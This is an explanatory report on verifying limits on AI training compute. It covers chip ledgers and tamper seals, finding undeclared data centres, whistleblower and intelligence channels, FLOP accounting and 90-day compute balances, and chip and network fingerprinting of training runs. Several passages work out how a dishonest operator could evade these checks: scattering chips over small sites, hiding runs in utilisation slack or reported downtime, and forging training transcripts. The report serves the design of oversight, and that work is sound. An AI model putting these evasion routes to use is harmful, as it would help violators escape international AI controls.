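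Seals don't depend on the chip's electronics, so they work equally well on a TPU and an Ascend. However, technicians have to break them to repair a server. If the example site replaces 2,000 faulty chips in a quarter, technicians will open about 22 servers a day, assuming one faulty chip in each. An inspector would have to be present for these repairs, or the verifier would have to accept broken seals and check the repairs afterwards.

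During a visit, inspectors can connect randomly chosen chips directly to a trusted device to confirm that they hold the right keys. This shows that those chips are in the building, but it doesn't rule out copies of the keys elsewhere. For self-designed chips, a verifier should therefore rely mainly on short-notice physical checks and seals, and treat pings as supporting evidence. With chips from an independent designer, the verifier could give pings more weight and visit less often.

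It is even harder to confirm the location of chips made outside the rule-maker's reach. American law can't make Huawei put signing keys in its Ascend chips or register the chips with an American landmark. China would have to impose these requirements itself, presumably in return for equivalent checks on American chips, and let outsiders watch the registration at its factories.

All of these methods work only on chips that the verifier already knows about. If the 20,000 chips in the warehouse had been registered at the factory and didn't respond, the verifier would at least know how many to look for. If nobody had registered them, no landmark would ping them, and the verifier would have to find the warehouse some other way.

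## Looking for undeclared data centres

The hidden warehouse in the example, with 20,000 chips, draws about 28 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Someone also had to fit out the building, connect it to a power supply, install the cooling, order the equipment and hire staff. Outsiders can sometimes notice these signs without the operator's help, but ordinary businesses produce them too.

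### What a site shows from outside

| Sign | How a verifier observes it | What else produces it | What published work has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images over several months | Warehouses and factories | Images track known sites well but are poor at finding new ones |
| Substation and backup generators | Satellite images, utility plans, air-quality permits | Factories and other large power users | Useful for estimating the size of a known site |
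| Cooling equipment | Detailed satellite or aerial images | Hospitals, hotels and offices, at smaller sizes | One test found every site above 10 MW and none of the four below |
| Heat | Thermal cameras on satellites or drones | Bitcoin mines and factories | A vendor's demonstration at one site |
| Grid demand | Utility records | Bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills | A steady 10 MW load is visible to the utility but could be many things |
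| Equipment orders | Customs and bank records | Ordinary data centres | Precedents in arms exports and banking |
| Staff | Tips, interviews, intelligence | Any secretive employer | Effectiveness unclear |

Most published work relies on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Seeing these features requires images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres per pixel.

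A verifier has the most time to find an undeclared data centre if it is newly built. Large AI sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Monthly images would therefore give at least a dozen chances to notice a site before it opened. A converted warehouse gives fewer chances because the building already exists.

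Images work well for checking what an operator says about a known site. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from 18 days earlier and found that parts of the foundations were still missing. At Colossus 1, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, when the owner had been offered permits for only 15.

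Finding a site from scratch is much harder, and the federation considers satellite images poorly suited to it, partly because of their cost. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over a country the size of China would cost about $144 million at that price. Analysts therefore usually start with a tip. For example, Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched the right county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

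Nuclear weapons monitoring offers an encouraging precedent: open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021 (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). But a data hall, unlike a missile silo, has many innocent lookalikes.

Thermal images can show that a building is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, and says it reveals activity at the cooling systems and substations. The building is a bitcoin mine, which illustrates that heat reveals little about what the computers are doing.

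Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. They draw a high, flat load day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, chip factories and the 137 bitcoin mines the US government has counted, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. The records belong to a utility, and in a country under suspicion the utility may answer to the government that is hiding the site.

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared sites need. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag possible money laundering. Customs records won't show chips made domestically, but they might show foreign electrical transformers or cooling units. Many other buyers order this equipment, so the verifier would have to match an order to a location.

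### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public map of AI data centres. In November 2025, the map covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

These percentages are not detection rates. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly in the United States, so much of the missing 54% is probably in places it hasn't studied yet and may not be hidden. Many of the sites on its map are there because a company announced them or a newspaper wrote about them, so the map's coverage doesn't imply that Epoch AI would find 46% of concealed sites.

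Once Epoch AI has located a site, it estimates the power of the computing hardware (the IT power) from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and the network.

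At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. At sites where another figure was available for comparison, the model's estimates of IT power were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI used the same comparisons to adjust the model, so they somewhat overstate its accuracy. A further analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

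An uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 71,000 to 140,000 chips for the example site. Satellite images could therefore expose an operator who declared 30,000 chips at a site that holds 100,000, but not one who declared 100,000 and ran 110,000.

Identifying the equipment correctly matters even more. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

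The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 on 237 megawatts of IT power, or 1.2 kilowatts each. By the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A hidden site with chips that efficient would need little more than a third of the power for the same computing, and every sign that depends on power or heat would shrink too.

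### One site of 140 megawatts or twenty of 7

The 140-megawatt figure for the example site is based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, close to the roughly 1.46 kilowatts that Epoch AI's method gives for an H100. The chip draws 700 watts. Servers and networking multiply that by about 1.74, and cooling and other losses at an efficient site multiply the result by about 1.2.

If the operator spread the same chips over twenty sites, each would have 5,000 chips and need 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little for power use to reveal a site.

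In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how the signs of a data centre become harder to detect as sites get smaller. They assume about 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
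| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set the threshold precisely, and the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a 7-megawatt site. It also doesn't show whether the classifier would detect sites whose owners try to conceal them.

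A verifier must also deal with false alarms. Suppose it searches 50,000 buildings for the twenty sites, and its classifier finds all twenty but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will also flag about 500 other buildings, so only one in 26 flagged buildings will be one of the sites. Checking the flagged buildings against electricity records could shorten the list. If those records also had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent of the classifier's, only about five of the other buildings would remain. In practice the errors would overlap and more would remain, because a building with a lot of cooling usually uses a lot of power.

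Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate probably leaves out many Chinese sites and companies' private ones. A 7-megawatt data centre is an ordinary size by these figures.

Splitting the chips among more sites gives the verifier more chances to find one. If each of the twenty sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Finding one site would reveal only 5,000 chips, but its invoices and staff might lead the verifier to the others.

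The 5% is invented, because there is little evidence to estimate the real chance from. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a probability of finding a concealed site. They think it would be hard to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Whether such sites would be found depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that there are no hidden sites, and it would be wrong to report that there are none.

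### Training across several sites

Twenty small sites matter most if they can train one model together. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. At the end of each step, the sites exchange their calculated corrections, combine them and update their copies before starting the next step.

This takes very fast links. Suppose the model has 400 billion weights, each correction takes two bytes, and all 100,000 chips together need about a second per step. Each site then has to send and receive 800 gigabytes every second, or 6.4 terabits per second in each direction. That would fill 64 links of 100 gigabits per second, which a verifier with access to network operators' records might well notice. But researchers have developed methods that exchange corrections less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the average falls to 64 gigabits per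 second, though the training works somewhat less well. High traffic is therefore a useful lead, but low traffic doesn't prove that sites are working separately.

Google trained its early Gemini models this way, linking groups of up to 4,096 TPUs in several data centres and keeping all the groups in step. Public estimates that Scher and Thiergart cite put the number of groups at 12 to 19, which would be roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they show only the minimum that developers can do now. But Google owned the sites and had its own fast network between them, so its success doesn't prove that twenty scattered sites with ordinary connections could do the same.

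Scher and Thiergart expect that a training run could be split over many sites at a price a government would accept. In their hypothetical example, splitting a run over twenty sites raises its cost by 30%, which wouldn't deter a state determined to break an agreement.

How much this matters depends on the limit. For a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, 5,000 of the example's chips would need 19 months, while all twenty sites together would need 29 days. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a 5,000-chip site could finish in six days on its own. Small sites are therefore dangerous under a strict limit, even if training across sites never works well.

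Either way, looking for large buildings isn't enough, which is the main reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips first. A ledger would show 100,000 missing chips whether they were in one building or twenty. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI when Scher and Thiergart wrote, so a verifier that inspected every medium-sized data centre would spend most of its time in buildings used for other work, some of them running classified government networks. They recommend watching construction as well.

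Counting chips can also limit how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, but it is far too high to be reassuring, since a million of the example's chips would complete 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes. If factories recorded every new chip, however, the verifier would only have to search for chips made before the records began.

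### Insiders and intelligence

People who work at a hidden site know things that satellites cannot see, including what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each able in principle to expose a violation by itself. They count satellite images only as a supplement. All three layers have precedents and need little new technology, but they call the layers' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

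The chance of a tip depends heavily on how many people work at the site. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of reporting a hidden site, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 workers and 18% with 20. The real chance would be lower if the operator chose people for their loyalty. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that smaller sites employ fewer people, so they produce fewer tips as well as weaker physical signs.

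Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes an article on whistleblowers who report undeclared clusters, chips diverted to secret sites, or other violations. They hope that some people involved in a secret project would themselves be worried about the danger. Even if nobody reports anything, the possibility that someone could may deter a government from starting such a project.

Few people will take that risk without protection. Wasil and colleagues recommend secure and anonymous ways to report, legal support, job protection, payment for information that proves correct, and cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders. They base the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. After the bank Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing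 customers' money, the three people who had reported it received $83 million.

Under that programme, the government protects employees from their employer. But a technician at a secret state data centre would be reporting the government itself, and might need a safe way out of the country more than a job guarantee. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence even when a superior orders it, which would at least give the technician a law to cite. Baker and colleagues would keep reports narrow in scope and out of public view. This should make the programme easier for developers to accept, since a report about hidden chips needn't expose trade secrets.

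A government could also stop its workers from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person. If the verifier routinely interviews many people, the government will find it harder to identify the one who talks. Inconsistencies between accounts can also expose lies, though a well-prepared group can keep to one story. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes research into lie detection, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such technology.

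Intelligence agencies can search without the suspected country's consent. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and banned interference with them. An AI agreement could include the same terms. Information from spies and intercepted messages is harder to use, because other countries can't easily check it and the agency may refuse to reveal its sources or methods. The United States and China would presumably each trust their own agencies and doubt the other's.

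Iran's secret nuclear work shows how a verifier can use a source it has no particular reason to trust. The opposition group that exposed the work in 2002 wanted to damage the Iranian government, so the IAEA could not rely on its word alone and sent inspectors to check. A tip about the warehouse would likewise give the verifier a specific place to check, instead of a whole country to search. The verifier could buy detailed images of the 25 square kilometres around the address, which would cost $7,500 even at $300 per square kilometre, and look for new cooling units before asking to go inside.

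## Measuring a training run and balancing the site's compute

Once the verifier has counted and located an operator's chips, it can work out how much computing they could have done over a few months. To compare that capacity with the work the operator declares, the verifier has to convert each declared training run into FLOP and then into hours of chip time.

### Two formulas for one run

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its parameters (another name for weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so passing a token through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and costs another 4N or so. For D tokens, this gives

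training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A token counts every time the model trains on it. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N counts only the parameters active for each token. If such a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 60 billion for each token, training it takes a tenth of the compute that its full size suggests.

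This parameter formula ignores some of the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service.

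The other standard formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For the example site, this gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, which is why the site needs three days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 29 to reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it works for any training method and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design. But it can't separate the declared run from anything else the same chips were doing.

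### Why the answers differ

The European Commission's annex includes a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware. The parameter formula gives the same result only if the model trained on 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number for any other language model in the annex. With that highest number, 36 trillion, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or spent some of those hours on other work.

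A difference this large is unusual. Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. One innocent cause is recomputation. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 8ND operations instead of the 6ND given by the formula. Breakdowns also waste time, and utilisation typically varies between 20% and 60%.

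A dishonest operator could use that range to hide another run. Suppose the operator of the example site declares a model with 600 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. The parameter formula gives 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator also declares that the run took 120 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), which would supply 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It explains the difference by saying that the run achieved only 33% utilisation, which is quite believable. But if the chips really achieved 40%, the run needed only 100 million chip-hours, and the other 20 million could have supplied 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a different run.

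The verifier can't rely on the operator's own utilisation figure. Developers usually calculate utilisation by counting the tokens they process per second, converting them to FLOP with the parameter formula, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the verifier then puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the result will automatically match the parameter formula's, even if some of the chip-hours went to a hidden run. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how fast the declared code should run, perhaps from a test on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. An operator could also write deliberately slow code for the test.

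Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require both estimates and treat an implausible mismatch, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch a crude lie about the size of a declared model, but not the hidden run in the example, where the mismatch is only 20%.

### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which work counts as training. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, used to take most of the computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, puts its share at 90–99% when the EU drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have put much more computing into other methods, and accounting rules treat these differently.

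The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives its recommendations in an *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues build on those recommendations in their proposal.

| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
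| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No specific rule | Doesn't count if the data could also train other models |
| Discarded runs | Don't count if only the lessons carry over | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | No specific rule | Doesn't count |
| Combining existing models | All their training counts | All of it counts if the developer trains the combination further | Depends on the method; sometimes only the largest model counts |
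| Number formats | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |
| Tolerance | 30% of the reported figure | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Minor techniques that add up to less than 20% |

**Reinforcement learning.** The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then favours the kinds of answer that scored well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to write the answers, another by a reference model, and a full training pass. Together these use 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a developer who counted only the training pass would leave out 40%. Failed attempts can add far more. By the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), if a model needs 20 attempts to solve a hard problem, generating them takes 40ND FLOP and training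 on the successful one takes 6ND. Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, all 20 attempts would count towards the total.

**Synthetic data** is training material generated by a model. The Commission counts all the compute used to generate it unless the data is public, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable data because a company that generates its own would otherwise report a higher total than one that buys the same data. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for the phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, although it calls this an extreme case.

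**Distillation.** A small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, the student DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. This makes sense if the teacher has its own total, since the same training would otherwise be counted in full for every student. A verifier should still ask which teacher was used, because it could be undeclared. Running the teacher also takes compute, and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter for each token. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, this comes to more than three times the compute for training the student itself.

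**Fine-tuning and combined models.** A developer that continues training an existing model adds the new compute to the original total. If it merges several models, the total depends heavily on the counting rule. For example, if it combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide compute, but have seen no evidence that this would become common.

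**Number formats.** Counting all operations equally is simple, but the hardware formula must then use the peak speed of the number format that the chips actually used. If the operator declares 16-bit training but uses faster 8-bit numbers, the verifier could underestimate the run by half. When several formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

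These choices can determine whether a developer exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, 1.8 × 10^24 on private synthetic data and 2.4 × 10^24 on an abandoned run, so that its chips perform 12.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Under the Commission's rule, the count is 10.2 × 10^24, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, it is 8.4 × 10^24, assuming that the synthetic data is reusable. Epoch AI would also get 8.4 × 10^24, because its estimates include pre-training and later training but not synthetic data.

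The Commission's 30% tolerance adds further uncertainty. A developer whose true total was 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP could report 7.9 × 10^24 in good faith and stay within the margin. That tolerance is reasonable for deciding which models deserve closer attention, but much too wide for checking a limit. On the example site's declared run of 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, a 30% margin is 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold.

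Leaving out discarded runs is also risky under an agreement that limits training. An operator could describe a forbidden run as a failed experiment and keep the weights. The verifier would need to check each discarded run against the limit. It also has to include discarded runs when it accounts for the chips' time, because those runs occupied the chips whether or not anyone used the result.

### A 90-day balance

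Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a register of what the chips did, which the verifier checks before asking whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. For the example site, a quarter's compute balance might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 216 | 100% |
| Declared training | 120 | 55.6% |
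| Declared inference | 70 | 32.4% |
| Downtime | 16 | 7.4% |
| Unexplained | 10 | 4.6% |

Ten million chip-hours equal the whole site running for 100 hours, or about 4,600 chips running all quarter. At 40% utilisation, they would supply about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A gap of less than 5% could therefore be large enough for a training run above the EU threshold.

The size of gap that matters depends on the limit:

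| Smallest forbidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's quarterly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32% |

A gap may have an innocent explanation, as with material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards. Suppose the verifier can confirm the declared training hours with a standard error of 3%, and the inference and downtime hours with a standard error of 10% each. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 8 million chip-hours. A verifier that acts only on gaps above two standard errors, or about 16 million chip-hours, would not act on the missing 10 million.

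Most of that uncertainty comes from inference. If the verifier could confirm inference as precisely as training, the alarm level would fall to about 9 million chip-hours, and the gap would exceed it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would still be far too small to detect. For a limit that low, a compute balance helps mainly by forcing an operator to keep its hidden runs small.

Customer records can help verify how much compute went to inference. Suppose the operator's main product is a model with 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Inference often achieves low utilisation because chips wait for data from memory or for customer requests, so the verifier assumes 10%. The declared 70 million chip-hours should then have processed about 126 trillion tokens. If customers' bills account for only 90 trillion, the operator needed about 50 million chip-hours and has to explain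 the other 20 million. It might say that its own staff used them, which no outside customer could confirm. Changing the assumed utilisation from 10% to 7% would also remove almost all of the discrepancy, so the verifier would have to measure utilisation.

A shorter accounting period would catch an operator that used the whole site for a hidden run. The missing 10 million chip-hours are 60% of the site's capacity for one week, so a weekly balance would be very hard to reconcile without them. If the operator spread the run evenly over the quarter, each weekly balance would show the same 4.6% gap. Frequent balances would therefore give operators a reason to run more slowly, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time.

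The operator might also get more out of the missing hours by improving a model it already has. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained o1 to reason with less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model. Scores on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although o1 also used more compute for each answer. A verifier therefore can't assume a gap is harmless just because it is too small for training a leading model from scratch.

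### Records in place of a cloud bill

For rented chips, Erben and colleagues would check declared runs against the cloud company's billing data. A developer that owns its chips has no such bill, but it still keeps its own records because idle hardware is expensive. The verifier has to look for people outside the company who hold matching evidence.

| Operator's record | What it shows | How a verifier can check it |
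|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which job used which chips, and when | Chip ledger, dates of saved models, staff interviews |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | How many tokens the run had processed by each date | Scheduler logs and the parameter formula |
| Power bills | Electricity use of the whole site | The utility's copy and the verifier's own meter |
| Failure and repair logs | Which chips stopped working, and for how long | Manufacturer's returns and restarts in the scheduler logs |
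| Customer bills and token counts | How much inference the site sold | A sample of customers, and audited revenue |
| Internal charges for chip time | Which departments used the site | Budgets, and interviews with the departments |

A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its logs are the closest substitute for a cloud bill, because they should cover all 216 million chip-hours. The verifier can first add up the entries and check whether any chip in the ledger is missing from the logs. Banning jobs from sharing a chip would help, since standard tools can't measure how much of the chip each job uses.

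Failure logs matter because a developer could easily hide work by reporting it as downtime. In the earlier chip ledger, the example site returned 2,000 faulty chips in a quarter. If each was out of use for a week, they account for only 336,000 of the site's 16 million chip-hours of downtime. Most of the rest would have to come from jobs that stopped when something broke. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, or some 4,300 times in 90 days. At that rate, each failure would have to stop the whole site for an average of just over two minutes, or part of it for proportionally longer, to account for the remaining downtime.

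That is plausible. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by about 1%, or just under two minutes per failure. But if most restarts in the scheduler logs took around 30 seconds, the operator would still have to explain roughly 12 million chip-hours of downtime.

A power bill covers everything on the site, including any undeclared chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would use about 302 gigawatt-hours in a quarter, of which the unexplained chip-hours would account for 14. The operator could not easily alter the bill if the verifier also had the utility's copy. But the bill doesn't show which job used the electricity, and chips draw different amounts of power on different jobs.

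Another check uses the model itself. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which could reveal that an operator understated a run. A better training method or a good teacher model could also explain an unusually high score, so the score would justify only further questions.

Honest operators will also have trouble getting their compute records to balance at first. CSET notes that there is no accounting standard for compute, and that record-keeping can differ even between divisions of one large company. One division might count a chip as busy from the time it is reserved, and another only while it is running a job. An agreement would need to settle such definitions in advance, and a trial quarter without penalties would show which ones cause trouble.

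Because large sites have so many chips and failures, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole site instead of logs for every chip. Site averages are not detailed enough for a verifier that suspects deception, since 4,600 chips on a hidden run would barely change them. The operator could keep the full logs on site and let the verifier check randomly chosen chips and days. If the operator had used false entries to hide the run, 4.6% of the daily records would be false, and 64 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the verifier would still have to recognise that record as false, and a log entry that names a permitted job doesn't prove that the chip ran it.

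## Checking that the declared work is the work done

An operator writes its own scheduler logs, so a verifier needs evidence of each job that the operator can't invent afterwards. The evidence could come from the chips' memory or from the cables that leave the site. The verifier could then rerun a sample of the declared work (recomputation) to see whether the result matches.

### Fingerprints from the chips' memory

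*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep traces of the models they train. The scheme depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash.

The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage and hashes the copy.
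2. The chip keeps the hash where the operator can't alter it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) from various points in the run. It gives the verifier hashes of these files.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their serial numbers and logged hashes, and look for signs of tampering.
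5. For each logged hash, the operator names the transcript that explains it. The verifier reruns short, randomly chosen segments of that transcript, each from one checkpoint to the next.
6. If the reruns match, the verifier uses the transcript to check whether the run obeyed the rules.

A chip in a large cluster holds only part of a model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers. Another run is very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so the part on one chip is enough to identify the run it came from.

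Suppose the 10 million unexplained chip-hours at the example site went to a hidden run on 4,600 chips. Shavit assumes each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, so nearly all of those chips would log the run within a quarter. Inspecting 64 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had logged it. The operator would then have to produce a transcript that leads to the weights that chip recorded, which is harder than inventing a log entry.

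Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. His figures for an owner of 100,000 H100s fit the example site:

| Limit on training (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 |

The calculation covers runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a verifier must therefore enter half that figure in the formula, which gives about 15,000 inspections a year. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the hidden run would occupy more chips, so about 6,100 inspections would be enough. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this site alone could need six to fifteen inspectors.

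The scheme also has to allow for chips that do other work. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some chips from logging. If the verifier exempted 1% of the chips at the example site, those 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

An operator that has trained a forbidden model could also try to forge a transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit builds on "proof of learning", a method for showing that a developer trained a model itself. Other researchers have already found ways to fool that method, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run.

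The verifier can make forgery harder by requiring the operator to hash its settings and data before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the weights will be. This doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because the model generates much of its training material as it learns. Shavit left open how to design a secure and efficient protocol. Since 2023, researchers have built software that repeats inference exactly and a prototype that proves it mathematically, but neither solves the problem of forged training transcripts.

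### Fingerprints from the network cables

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware that the operator can't alter. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid this dependence by collecting evidence outside the chips. They would put network taps, devices that record or fingerprint data passing through a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would usually sit just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, before the data spreads out to the servers.

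The taps are part of a gateway that overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. The gateway sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. It also hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the contents.

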